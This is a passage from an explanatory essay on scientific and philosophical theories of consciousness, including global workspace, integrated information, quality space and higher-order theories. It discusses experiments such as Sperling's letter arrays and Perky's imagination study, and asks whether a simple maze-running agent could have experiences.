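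An easier reply is that the traveller's words may change their meaning while his visual experiences keep their content, though according to the encyclopedia few philosophers have pursued it. This seems to follow from Dretske's account of the senses. If evolution gave the traveller's visual state the function of indicating blue, moving doesn't change his ancestry, so the state still represents blue and is now wrong whenever he looks at the sky. The drawback is that he misperceives every colour for the rest of his life, even though he gets along perfectly well.

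Even if Block's argument works, it counts against only some versions of the second claim. The traveller's visual states still produce the same expectations, bring back the same memories and guide the same movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that how the sky looks could still be a matter of functional role inside the head.

### Competition, amplification, ignition and broadcast

Global workspace theory holds that a representation becomes an experience when it is available for thought and action. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version that links it to particular brain networks. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work at the same time, most of them without any experience.

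Separate systems analyse the friend's voice, the smell of the onions, and the signals from the hand. Their results first compete to enter the workspace, because only a little can enter at once. What gets in depends on how strong the signals are and what the person is trying to do. The signals from a burn are strong, so they usually get in.

In the next stage, amplification, cells in the front and sides of the brain, which have long connections to distant regions, send signals back to the areas representing the burn. This strengthens the activity there while rival activity fades. The stronger activity drives the long-range cells harder, and beyond a certain threshold the loop sustains itself. Activity then suddenly spreads through much of the brain, which is called ignition. A signal that stays below the threshold may still affect a reflex or a guess, but it soon dies away.

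After ignition, the workspace broadcasts the information that the left palm is burnt to the systems for memory, evaluation, planning and speech. The person can then cry out, remember the last burn, work out where the cold tap is, and stop listening to their friend. According to the theory, being conscious of the burn is just having this information available to all these systems.

Workspace theory could also explain why the five links would produce an experience only together. Broadcasting makes one representation available for all five at once, and TN's representation of the barrier was apparently never broadcast.

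In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene looked for ignition by flashing a digit for 16 milliseconds and following it with a mask after a variable delay. People usually missed the digit when the delay was short and saw it when the delay was long. As the delay grew, early activity in the visual areas changed gradually or not at all. Activity from about 270 milliseconds after the digit jumped when the delay reached roughly the length at which people began to report seeing the digit.

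These volunteers had to report what they saw, so the late activity might have come from preparing a report. Researchers have since run many experiments in which people don't report what they see. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) reviews them and finds that activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, usually falls a good deal, while activity in the sensory areas hardly changes. But in most of the experiments, some prefrontal areas still respond differently depending on what people see. So broadcasting may be less widespread than Dehaene's theory predicted, though frontal areas probably do more than prepare reports.

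### A test that neither theory passed

Supporters of workspace theory and of integrated information theory, which ties experience to the way the parts of a system affect one another, published the results of a joint experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). They had agreed in advance on the method, each theory's predictions, and how they would interpret the possible outcomes. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, with magnetic sensors outside the head, and with electrodes that patients already had inside their skulls for medical reasons.

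| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain should represent what people see | The prefrontal cortex as well as the sensory areas | The back of the brain, with nothing added by the front |
| What should happen while a picture stays on the screen | A brief ignition when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture lasts |
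| Which areas should synchronise | Frontal and sensory areas, briefly | Areas at the back of the brain, throughout |

Activity in some visual areas lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted. But the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation that the theory predicted at the back of the brain, which is a serious problem for a theory that explains experience by how such areas are connected. Frontal and visual areas synchronised briefly, as workspace theory predicted, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing people were looking at. However, it carried little or none about which way a face or object was turned, although people could see this clearly. There was also generally no ignition when the picture disappeared.

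The missing ignition matters because workspace theorists had predicted that ignition would occur. If people are conscious of a picture vanishing, the workspace should update. A defender could reply that the volunteers had no reason to care when a picture vanished and may not have noticed, but this would have been more convincing before the results came in. The missing information about orientation is a deeper problem because a face turned to the left looks different from one turned to the right. The theory has to explain how people experience this difference if the frontal part of the workspace doesn't represent it. Perhaps the frontal cells sustain the detailed activity in the visual areas without copying it.

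The experiment couldn't settle whether broadcasting makes a representation felt. All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment compared different experiences rather than comparing experience with no experience.

### Do people experience more than they can access?

Block believes that people experience more at any moment than they can access, and he often appeals to an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. People could name only four or five of them, though they often insisted that they had seen more. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone sounded just after the letters had gone, to indicate which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in whichever row the tone indicated. They didn't know in advance which tone would sound, so they must still have retained about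 three quarters of every row, or nine letters, when they heard it. When the tone came a second after the letters had gone, this advantage almost disappeared.

Block accepts people's reports that they saw all the letters. If they experienced nine or more in detail but could hold only about four in working memory, which keeps information ready for immediate use, then they experienced more than they could access. Block calls this "overflow".

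One reply is that people saw that there were letters everywhere but experienced the shapes of only a few. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested this by secretly replacing some letters in such displays with rotated or mirror-image ones. People tended to believe they had seen ordinary letters. Their impression of a full display of letters was partly a guess, so their confidence is weak evidence that they experienced each shape.

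Alternatively, the tone may have made people conscious of a row that their brains had only stored until then. Claire Sergent and colleagues reported in 2013 that people were more likely to say they had seen a faint striped patch when a cue drew their attention to where it had been, even if the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch vanished. The sound of the drill in Block's example may likewise have been stored but not conscious until the person noticed it. Neither result proves that Sperling's volunteers didn't experience the other rows, but both show how the volunteers could have done so well, and felt so sure, without overflow.

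Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett object more broadly that science can't study an experience that nobody can access, according to Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness is a process not a moment*. At most, this shows that such experiences would be hard to confirm. Block argues that they best explain what people say and do, and doesn't claim to observe them.

The overflow in Sperling's result is also less of a problem for Tye than for workspace theory, because Tye requires a felt content to be available, not to have reached the workspace. Before the tone, each row was ready to affect what the person believed, so it may well have been poised even though the workspace had not yet broadcast it.

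### Remembering a face without picturing it

Information may also be accessible without the expected experience. Someone who keeps a friend's face in mind for a few seconds can describe it, compare it with other faces and act on what they remember. The content is as widely available as anything in the workspace, but thinking of the face isn't like seeing it, and access doesn't seem to explain the difference.

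People with aphantasia, who report little or no visual imagery, make this problem harder. Some do as well as other people on tasks that seem to require images, such as judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. If they do this by broadcasting a visual representation of the object, that representation is in the workspace without the experience that normally goes with it.

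People with aphantasia may be doing it another way, perhaps by describing the object to themselves or by using their sense of space. In 2018 Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson asked people to imagine a coloured pattern and then showed a different pattern to each eye, which makes people see first one and then the other. Most people tend to see the pattern they have just imagined. People with aphantasia didn't, which suggests that they lack the visual representation and aren't merely failing to feel it.

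Workspace theorists can also say that a remembered face is conscious, but as a thought or a faint image, because remembering a face activates the visual areas much less than seeing one. This answer is reasonable, but it depends partly on activity in the sensory areas. Broadcasting might then explain why a representation is conscious at all, but not why it feels like seeing.

### Two conditions for one consciousness

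Mudrik and colleagues, who include two of the leaders of the 2025 collaboration, build on this division of labour. They think Block was right to distinguish experience from access but wrong to treat them as two types of consciousness. They propose that a content must meet two conditions to be conscious. Its structure must give it a distinctive quality, which makes it "potentially phenomenal", and other systems must have access to it.

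Mudrik and colleagues compare the dispute with an old one about colour vision. One theory explained colour vision by three kinds of receptor in the eye, and the other by pairs of opposed colours such as red and green. Both turned out to be right, because each described a different stage of the process. They suggest that, similarly, theories about sensory areas may explain what gives an experience its quality, and workspace theory may explain how the content becomes conscious. They read the 2025 results as partial support for both sides.

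If Mudrik and colleagues are right, Block's uncued letters were unconscious unless some other system had access to them. Block would object that this settles the dispute by definition. They deny that their proposal is only about words, because it changes what a theory of consciousness has to explain. But their standard for access is very low, since the content need only be able to have some minimal influence on thought or behaviour. TN's representation of the barrier affected where he walked, so it seems to meet that standard. To explain why he had no experience of the barrier, they would have to say that his representation lacked the right structure, or require more access.

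Mudrik and colleagues also say that an artificial system could have access to its own internal states without having any experience. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like set of representations in language models. By Mudrik and colleagues' standard, such a finding could show at most that a model meets the access condition.

### What this means for the maze agent

On Dretske's view, the maze agent has no experiences. Its map got its function from learning, which makes the map more like a set of thoughts, and its ability to tell the five places apart came from a designer rather than evolution. How the agent came about is an odd reason to deny that it feels anything. If someone had bred the same program by letting thousands of agents compete for food, its sensors would presumably have acquired their functions through selection, yet it would work in exactly the same way.

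The answer is less definite under Tye's theory. The signal for "junction" is ready to affect what the agent predicts and which way it turns. If the agent's predictions count as beliefs and its hunger as a desire, the signal is what Tye calls poised. But the signal is only one of five labels and carries no detail beyond what the agent can classify, so it probably isn't nonconceptual. A camera might supply that detail, and then the answer would depend on whether a table of predictions counts as a set of beliefs.

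The agent currently has no workspace, because no signals compete to enter one. We could easily add one by giving the agent separate signals for smell, light and position, boosting the strongest until it passes a threshold, and copying that signal to the parts that predict, store, replay, evaluate and choose. If broadcasting is all that experience requires, these few extra lines of code would make the agent conscious.

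Most workspace theorists would require something much closer to a human workspace, but it is hard to say how close. *The Negative Semantic Argument* raises this problem for animals, whose minds resemble ours in some respects and not in others. The resemblance comes in degrees, but according to the essay it makes no sense to say that an animal's states are conscious to some degree. The same problem would arise for a series of agents with gradually richer workspaces.

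For Mudrik and colleagues, the agent easily passes the access test, since any entry in its table can affect which way it turns. Whether it feels anything would depend on whether the table has the kind of structure that gives a content its quality, and they leave the description of that structure to other theories.

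## Does the structure of a map settle how an experience feels?

People usually describe how scarlet looks by comparing it with other colours. It is very like crimson, somewhat like orange and nothing like blue. Some philosophers think a complete and exact list of such comparisons, covering every other possible experience, would capture everything about how scarlet looks. If they are right, these similarities and differences are the kind of structure that gives a content its quality, which Mudrik and colleagues didn't specify.

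### A place among possible experiences

The philosopher David Rosenthal and others have developed this idea into quality space theory. A quality space is an arrangement of possible experiences in which similar ones lie close together, and the theory identifies each quality by its place in the arrangement. Rosenthal measures the distances by discriminability, which is how well someone can tell the corresponding stimuli apart. If a person often confuses a scarlet card with a crimson one but never with a blue one, scarlet lies closer to crimson than to blue in that person's space. Measuring the distances by how alike two experiences feel would be circular, because the theory has to explain how they feel.

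*Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes how researchers compare such spaces with the brain. People judge, for example, which of three pictures is the odd one out, and the researchers use many such judgements to build a table of the distances between all the stimuli. They make a second table from the differences between patterns of brain activity and check whether the two match. A computer can work out which colour someone is looking at from activity in either of two visual areas, V1 (the primary visual cortex) or V4. But the distances between the patterns match the distances between the colours only in V4, which suggests that V4 has more to do with how colours look.

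Researchers can use this method without accepting structuralism, the claim that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the kind of experience it is. The distances between cities can help someone identify Paris on an unlabelled map, but Paris would still be Paris if Rome were somewhere else. Structuralists, by contrast, hold that scarlet wouldn't be scarlet if its relations to the other colours were different.

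The method also assumes that an experience has a definite place in the space before anyone measures it. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (2025) questions this because measuring an experience generally affects it. Someone who has just compared a scarlet card with an orange one may see more orange in the scarlet than before.

### Remembering how colours compare

Few people could draw their own colour space, let alone one that included every sound, smell and touch. Hakwan Lau and his colleagues suggested in 2022 that people know their quality space through implicit memory, as they know how to ride a bicycle. On this account, seeing red includes automatically remembering how red compares with everything else one could experience.

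Two features of the brain's sensory areas could make this possible. Their coding is sparse, meaning each stimulus activates only a few cells, which can serve as its address. It is also smooth, meaning similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of cells. Suppose scarlet activates ten cells, crimson activates nine of those and one other, and blue activates ten different cells. A system that had learned this layout would have the information that scarlet is close to crimson and far from blue. Lau and his colleagues think the prefrontal cortex has learned the layout, because it can direct attention to a particular feature by sending signals back to the right sensory cells.

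More complex experiences also draw on explicit memory, the kind people can put into words. The taste of steamed grouper with soy sauce, for example, depends partly on recognising the fish and remembering earlier meals.

The mantis shrimp seems to have separate colour categories rather than a smooth colour space. Each of its sensors either detects its colour or doesn't, so nothing in its visual system makes red more like purple than like green. If Lau and his colleagues are right, a mantis shrimp couldn't see red as people do, even if it reliably recognised red things.

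A smooth space is useful because it lets an animal apply what it has learned about one thing to similar things, and notice when something is new. The maze agent can't do this because it replays steps between five labelled places, and no two labels are more alike than any other two. If it came across a sixth place that looked much like the food box, it would have no basis for predicting food there.

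Direct evidence that the prefrontal cortex stores a quality space is limited. In one study, people imagined moving through a space of mixtures of two smells, and part of their prefrontal cortex showed a regular pattern of activity like that of grid cells. But the participants had learned to navigate this space for the experiment, so the pattern may reflect the task more than how they experienced the smells.

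Lau and his colleagues think that a smooth space isn't enough for experience, and that a further mechanism has to classify a signal as coming from the real world before anyone experiences it. They doubt that fruit flies are conscious, even though a fruit fly's sense of smell also has sparse and smooth coding.

### Swapping scarlet and crimson

Suppose someone's quality space contains only three colours. Scarlet and crimson are 1 unit apart, and each is 4 units from blue. Swapping scarlet and blue would change the structure, because blue would then be 1 unit from crimson instead of 4. But swapping scarlet and crimson would leave every distance the same. We can therefore use the distances to identify blue, as the colour that is 4 units from both of the others, but not to work out which of the other two is scarlet. If there were nothing more to how these colours look than this structure, scarlet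 and crimson would look the same.

The maze agent's map has a similar problem. If we exchange the two arms and also the two boxes, every number in its table stays the same, so the pattern doesn't show which arm leads to food. Which arm does depends on how the agent's states connect to the actual boxes, and on which box satisfies its hunger.

We can remove the symmetry by adding orange, at a distance of 2 from scarlet, 3 from crimson and 5 from blue. Scarlet and crimson can no longer swap places, because scarlet is closer to orange. Each of the four colours now has a unique set of distances to the others.

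Real colour space also has asymmetries. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, one of its axes runs from red to green and another from blue to yellow. If that were the whole structure, we could flip either axis without changing the distance between any two colours. But the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and so closer to white. If someone had grown up with yellow and blue exchanged, they would presumably judge similarities differently from other people. This helps structuralists answer the worry that two people could agree in all their colour judgements while one saw blue wherever the other saw yellow.

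However, asymmetry only helps tell the colours apart once we know that the space is made of colours. Newman's objection still applies, since four villages joined by roads of the right lengths would have the same structure. A structuralist can reply that the distances must come from a perceiver telling stimuli apart, which rules out the villages. But this doesn't rule out a machine that sorts tins of paint, or unconscious perception.

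*Quality-space theory in olfaction* accepts this consequence. It argues that because people can tell stimuli apart unconsciously, the theory explains mental qualities whether or not anyone is conscious of them. Quality space theorists see this as an advantage, since they can study qualities without first explaining consciousness. But a colour's place in the space could then explain only why an experience is of scarlet and not of crimson, and something else has to explain why there is an experience at all. This fits Levine and Kriegel's distinction between qualitative and subjective character.

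### Colours that nobody is seeing

Fleming and Shea distinguish two ways in which a quality space might affect experience. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees represents only that temperature, not the rest of its scale. If colour experience is similar, people experience relations only between the colours they are currently seeing, as when a red apple stands out against green leaves. The blue dot on a phone's map, by contrast, shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the map. If colour experience is like that, the look of red depends partly on colours the person isn't seeing, and a creature that could only ever experience one kind of flash wouldn't see it as having any particular colour.

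To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to change a part of the space far from red, then recreate the exact pattern of activity that red originally produced. If the look of red depends on the whole space, red should now look different. Nobody has managed this. The techniques for controlling individual cells work best in animals, which can't easily show how red looks to them.

The result would matter to Dehaene's version of workspace theory, in which the workspace contains its own full copy of what people are conscious of. If the whole quality space affects how red looks, the prefrontal cortex would have to copy the whole space. That seems unlikely, because prefrontal activity exaggerates differences that matter for the current task and plays down others. Some workspace theorists hold instead that sensory areas keep the details and share them without making a copy. Either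 result would be compatible with their view, and with theories that locate experience in the sensory areas themselves.

The neuroscientist Rafael Malach has suggested that the structure of the whole space lies in lateral connections, which link neighbouring cells within a sensory area. In 2017 Chen Song and colleagues reported suggestive evidence. They trained people in a way meant to strengthen the connections between two places in the visual field, and the apparent distance between untrained places changed too. The training may also have changed how the cells responded to what people saw, so the result doesn't prove that connections matter apart from the cells' activity.

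Song (2025), in *Understanding the qualitative nature of human consciousness*, supports the approach but thinks researchers still need to show how to get from judgements of similarity to what an experience is like, and how to connect what it is like with the nature of brain activity. *Beyond Accommodation*, a commentary, argues that integrated information theory had already predicted many of Fleming and Shea's points, including the importance of lateral connections, and that other theories are merely adjusting to them. This criticism is fair for any theory that could accept either result of the proposed experiment, because neither result would count much in that theory's favour.

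### Two networks that do the same job

Integrated information theory also treats the quality of an experience as a structure, but defines that structure by how the parts of a system affect one another, not by which stimuli a person can tell apart. *Of maps and grids* (Grasso, Haun and Tononi, 2021) illustrates the theory with two simulated networks that turn an eye towards a bright dot.

Each network has seven receptors in a row, seven middle units called A to G, and four muscles. Each receptor connects to one middle unit, and the middle units control the muscles. If the active units are all on one side of D, the central unit, the muscles pull unevenly and the eye turns until the dot falls on the central receptor. In the network called the grid, weak lateral connections also link neighbouring middle units. The network called the map has no such connections. Both are internal maps in the usual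 sense, because the order of the middle units matches the order of positions on the retina.

A middle unit is either on or off. At each time step, it adds up the weights of all its inputs that are on, which are 1 from itself, 0.4 from its receptor and, in the grid, 0.075 from each neighbour. If the total is s, the probability that the unit will be on at the next step is

P = s⁵ / (0.63⁵ + s⁵).

P is one half when s equals the threshold, 0.63, and the exponent, 5, makes P rise steeply around that point. When the dot first reaches a receptor, the middle unit is off, so s is 0.4. Since 0.4⁵ is about 0.010 and 0.63⁵ is about 0.099, P is about 0.09. If one neighbour in the grid is already on, s is 0.475 and P is about 0.20.

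| State of a middle unit | Probability of being on next: map | Probability of being on next: grid, one neighbour on |
|---|---|---|
| Off, and its receptor is on | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| On, and its receptor is off | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Units in the grid therefore tend to come on a little sooner and stay on a little longer, but this barely changes what the eye does. In 2,000 simulated trials, both networks usually centred the dot within 50 steps. Grasso and colleagues also ran each network 10,000 times with a wandering dot and calculated how likely each pattern of muscle activity was for each position of the dot. The two networks' results correlated at 0.97. Someone recording from the middle units could work out the dot's position about equally well in either network.

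### Why only the grid would feel extended

Integrated information theory starts from features that its supporters find in every experience: it exists for its own subject, and it is specific, unified, definite and made up of related parts. The theory turns each feature into a requirement for a physical system. Because an experience is unified, for example, the units that support it must affect one another in a way that would be lost if they were divided into independent parts.

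Suppose we cut every connection between units A to C and units D to G. In the map, this changes nothing, because there were no connections to cut. According to the theory, the map's middle layer is seven separate things. In the grid, unit D is more likely to turn on if C is already on, and the cut removes this influence. The grid's layer does something as a whole that its parts don't do separately.

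Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, show how to measure the loss, using a similar grid with eight units and stronger lateral connections. Suppose units C and D are both off. This makes some of their possible next states more likely than others. Let p(S) be the probability of a next state S, and let p_cut(S) be its probability when random noise replaces the signals across a cut. The difference made by the cut is the largest value of

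|p(S) log(p(S)/p_cut(S))|

for any state S. Haun and Tononi try every possible cut and keep the smallest difference, because the units don't form a whole if there is any way to divide them without loss. The smallest difference is 0.081 for the effects of C and D on their next state, and 0.052 for the causes of their present state. The lower of these figures, 0.052, is the pair's integrated information. Because it is above zero, the theory counts C and D together as a "distinction", a part of the system's structure in its own right.

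In the seven-unit grid, 79 of the 127 possible groups of units are distinctions. Each unit is a distinction by itself, because it affects its own next state. A and B form a distinction because they are neighbours, and A and C form one because both are connected to B. A and D don't, because they have no connections in common. A larger group is a distinction as long as no gap between its members is wider than one unit.

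Haun and Tononi compare this structure with the experience of looking at the night sky. We can pick out spots of any size in it, and larger spots contain smaller ones. Where two spots overlap, the shared region is also a spot, and the two together make a larger spot. Haun and Tononi argue that the sky feels extended because of these relations. If a spot contained no smaller spots, for instance, it would be like a point.

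The distinctions in the grid have the same relations. The groups BCD and CDE overlap in CD and together make BCDE, and both CD and BCDE are also distinctions. According to the theory, the felt extension of space is a structure of this kind. The map has only its seven single units, which don't overlap, so it has nothing that could correspond to extended space. Haun and Tononi found that a randomly connected network with as many units and connections as the grid doesn't have the right structure either.

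Grasso and colleagues conclude that the map can't contain any experience. This seems too strong under their own theory, because each unit of the map has a tiny structure of its own. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrated information theory* that the theory allows for experiences with only one part. The map may therefore have seven one-part experiences, none of which has any size.

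The match between the grid and felt space is impressive, and Barrett and colleagues say that no other major theory has produced anything like it. But the books on a shelf also form groups that overlap, combine and contain one another. Supporters of the theory can answer that only groups held together by cause and effect count, but this still doesn't explain why such a causal structure should feel like anything. In *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, Velmans (2022) makes the same objection to a rival account that uses projective geometry to describe felt space. The first theory's supporters reply that the experience and the structure are one thing, so there is nothing further to explain. They need evidence beyond the match to show this.

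Some of their evidence comes from brain damage. Areas at the back of the cortex have many lateral connections, and people who lose such an area on one side can stop experiencing part of space, even in imagination, often without noticing that anything is missing. A group of cells deeper in the brain that helps control the eyes has few lateral connections, and damage there affects visual experience only indirectly. But the two regions differ in many other ways, and a workspace theorist would point out that the cortical areas are much better connected to the systems for memory, planning and speech.

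The theory also has a strange consequence, because the grid has this structure even when all its units are off. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a bigger grid of inactive logic gates has more total integrated information, written Φ, with no upper limit. Since Φ is the amount of consciousness under the theory, such a grid could be far more conscious than a person. Barrett and colleagues reply that its experience would be extremely simple, an empty space in which nothing ever happened. This makes the result less alarming, but many people will still find it hard to believe that switched-off gates experience anything.

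### What about colour?

In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) argue that an experience has a structure of its own, and that it resembles or differs from other experiences because of that structure. They reject the idea that an experience gets its quality from its relations to other possible experiences. Their view would solve the problem with scarlet and crimson, because the two colours would have different internal structures even if they could change places without altering any distance.

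But nobody can yet say what those structures are. People can find smaller regions within a region of the sky, but they can't find any parts in the redness of red. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi suggest that colours come from small groups of densely connected cells, and hope to discover the structure of red by studying those cells. They describe this as an open research programme. For now, quality space theory offers a more detailed account of colour than integrated information theory does, but a less detailed account of space.

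### The same behaviour without the loops

The grid and the map behave almost identically, but according to the theory, only the grid could feel extended. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that cases like this are a serious problem for the theory. Their unfolding argument relies on the result that for any system with feedback and a Φ above zero, there could be another that responds to every input in exactly the same way but has no feedback and a Φ of zero (*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, 2020).

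We can unfold the grid, for example, by building a separate copy of its seven middle units for each time step. A trial of 50 steps would need 350 units. Each unit sends signals only to the next copy, using the same weights as before, and the receptors and muscles connect to each copy in turn. The eye would move with exactly the same probabilities, but no middle unit could affect itself or receive a signal from a unit it had affected.

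Nobody is going to build an unfolded copy of a whole human brain, because at one copy of each neuron per millisecond, a single second of activity in 86 billion neurons would take 86 trillion units. But if someone did, it would say everything the original said, including that it was enjoying the view. Scientists find out what people experience mainly from what they say and do. If they believed the unfolded brain, they would have to reject the theory, and if they didn't, they would be relying on the theory they were meant to be testing.

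Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2019 that consciousness science should go beyond functionalism and behaviourism. One way is to start from one's own experience, which one doesn't have to infer from behaviour. Doerig and two colleagues answered that first-person experience can't rescue the theory. They seem to be right about the unfolded brain, because it would insist as firmly as an ordinary brain that it knew its own experience.

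A better reply is that the argument may also threaten other theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes a system's algorithm, an abstract description of its steps, from the causal structure of the physical parts that carry them out. Integrated information theory is about the causal structure. Theories about the algorithm can avoid the objection only if the unfolded system still counts as following the same algorithm. Ignition in workspace theory, for example, depends on activity that sustains itself through a loop, and an unfolded brain would have no loops. A workspace theorist must either say that a long chain of copies counts as a workspace, or deny that the unfolded brain is conscious and face the same objection as integrated information theory.

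The distinction also applies to the maze agent, because an ordinary computer running the agent has a physical structure quite unlike the agent's table. According to integrated information theory, whether the computer feels anything depends on how its circuits affect one another, not on whether the program predicts, remembers or values anything. If the theory is right, the second claim is false, because all five links could be present in a system with no unified experience.

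Grasso, Hendren and Tononi's theory predicts that a change in the brain's causal structure will change what someone experiences, even if brain activity and behaviour stay much the same. They say that failing to find this would count against the theory. For example, damage to part of the visual cortex should leave a blind patch and also warp the space around it, as if the edges of the patch had been sewn together. Researchers are now testing this. The theory also predicts that silent cells contribute to felt space only if they are still able to fire.

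These predictions could turn out to be wrong. But to find out whether people experience space as warped, researchers will have to ask them or test how they judge distances. Any warping they detect will therefore come with a change in behaviour, and a functionalist could explain the warping by the same change in how the brain works. Such experiments could refute the theory, but they couldn't show that causal structure matters when everything a person says and does stays the same.

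Φ also has a mathematical problem. Calculating it requires knowing how likely each next state is, given only the present state. Barrett and colleagues point out that, at the levels of detail scientists work with, what a brain does next usually also depends on its earlier states, so Φ isn't properly defined for brains. Nobody has calculated it for any real physical system. One related measure records how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and doctors have used the measure to assess patients with brain injuries. These findings are useful evidence about consciousness, but other theories can explain them too.

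### Fading qualia

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation must have the same experiences. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If an all-silicon brain would feel nothing, then experience would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which would be very odd, or fade gradually. If it faded, the person might look at a bright red tomato halfway through and experience only a pale pink, yet sincerely say that it looked bright red. Chalmers found it implausible that someone thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience. He concluded that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

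Integrated information theory can probably accept this conclusion, because the chips would be connected in the same way as the neurons. But a similar thought experiment, in which we gradually weaken the grid's lateral connections, is a problem for the theory. When the connections are at a tenth of their original strength, having one neighbour on raises a unit's chance of coming on only from 9.4 to 10.2 per cent. The eye still finds the dot, but the grid is less integrated. When the connections reach zero, the grid becomes seven separate units.

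Neither network can describe what it experiences, so we can imagine making the same change to someone's visual cortex while adjusting other connections to preserve their behaviour. They would still say that the sky looked vast, although according to the theory it would no longer look extended to them at all. This is at least as hard to believe as Chalmers's tomato case.

A supporter of the theory could accept that people can be this badly wrong, since the theory separates what a system experiences from what it does. Or they could say that in a real brain, weakening the lateral connections would change how people described space, as Song's training experiment suggests. The second answer is more believable, but it implies that the brain differs from the grid and the map, which behave almost the same with or without lateral connections.

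## Must a system represent its own states for them to be felt?

Chalmers found it implausible that someone could experience pale pink while sincerely reporting bright red. According to some theories, this couldn't happen, because what a person experiences depends on how they represent their own mental states. If someone's brain represents them as seeing bright red, they experience bright red, whatever their visual areas are doing.

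These are versions of higher-order theory. A first-order state represents something in the world or the body, while a higher-order state represents another state of the same system. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* describes the idea these theories share, known as the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if its owner is aware of being in it. A driver who gets home with no awareness of the last few miles must have represented the road, since she stayed on it. By this principle, she didn't experience the road if she wasn't aware of seeing it.

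If this is right, the second claim is false as it stands, because a system could have a representation with all five links but never represent itself as having that representation. Higher-order theorists disagree about what the extra representation is and how a brain produces it.

### Thoughts about one's own states

David Rosenthal, whose quality space theory explains what makes scarlet differ from blue, holds that the higher-order state is a thought, such as "I am seeing red". The thought has to seem direct to the person having it. If a doctor worked out from a scan that she had an unfelt pain, the pain would stay unfelt, because her thought about it would rest on inference. The higher-order thought is usually unconscious, but it is still enough to make the red conscious, which avoids a regress. It would become conscious only if a further thought represented it, and LeDoux and Brown (2017),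 in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, note that Rosenthal keeps the word "introspection" for this rarer case.

The theory requires sensory qualities that nobody is conscious of. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, cites an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues in which a coloured stimulus that people didn't consciously see affected how they processed the mask that hid it. The effect depended on whether the two matched in surface colour, and a match in spectral reflectance didn't produce it. In another experiment, Diana Raffman showed people pairs of patches whose colours differed too little to notice. When people judged a pair the same and then adjusted a disc to match it, their settings still followed the small changes from pair to pair. Rosenthal concludes that they registered differences in quality that were not part of how the patches consciously looked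 to them.

A critic could say that the brain sorted these colours without any colour quality. Rosenthal replies that if something else did the sorting in unconscious cases, it could do it in conscious cases too, and the qualities would play no part. This doesn't follow, because two different processes can produce the same result. But his examples make it harder to assume that a quality and the awareness of it always occur together.

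### Is it real, imagined or noise?

Hakwan Lau's version relies on an automatic process instead of a thought. A signal in the visual areas might come from the outside world, from imagination or memory, or from random activity. Lau proposes that a process he calls perceptual reality monitoring, probably in the prefrontal cortex, sorts these signals by source. A person has an ordinary visual experience when this process classifies a signal as coming from the world now. In blindsight, it may classify a useful signal as noise. In dreams and hallucinations, it misclassifies an internal signal as external. People who know they are dreaming still find that the dream looks real, so the classification can't simply be a belief.

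In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why a brain would need to distinguish what it imagines from what it sees. Someone choosing a couch can imagine turning it to check whether it will fit through the door, because they have learned how objects look when they move. A separate system for imagining would need its own copy of all this knowledge. Copying only the image wouldn't help, because a still image of the couch doesn't show how it would look when turned. Reusing the visual system is more efficient, but the brain must then keep track of whether the couch is really there.

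No single cue seems to be enough to tell imagining from seeing. Imagined scenes usually have less detail than seen ones, but some are very vivid. Deliberate control is a sign of imagining, but images also come to mind on their own, and people deliberately direct their attention when they look at real things. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea therefore expect the brain to weigh several cues flexibly. Their argument explains why it would be useful for the brain to sort its signals, but not why sorting them should make any of them felt.

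### When people mistake imagination for sight

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. They all took the pictures for their own imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming updated her experiment in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). They asked people online to imagine stripes tilted left or right while looking at flickering noise. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes faded in, with either the imagined tilt or the opposite one. The researchers then asked whether any stripes had been on the screen. Each person could answer only once, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would start looking for them.

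The experiment compared three ways the brain might combine a signal of strength X from the screen with one of strength V from imagination to produce a result, P. Suppose people judge the stripes to be real when P is above 2.5.

- The brain keeps the signals apart, so P = X.
- It discounts whatever the person meant to imagine, so P = X − V.
- It adds them together, so P = X + V.

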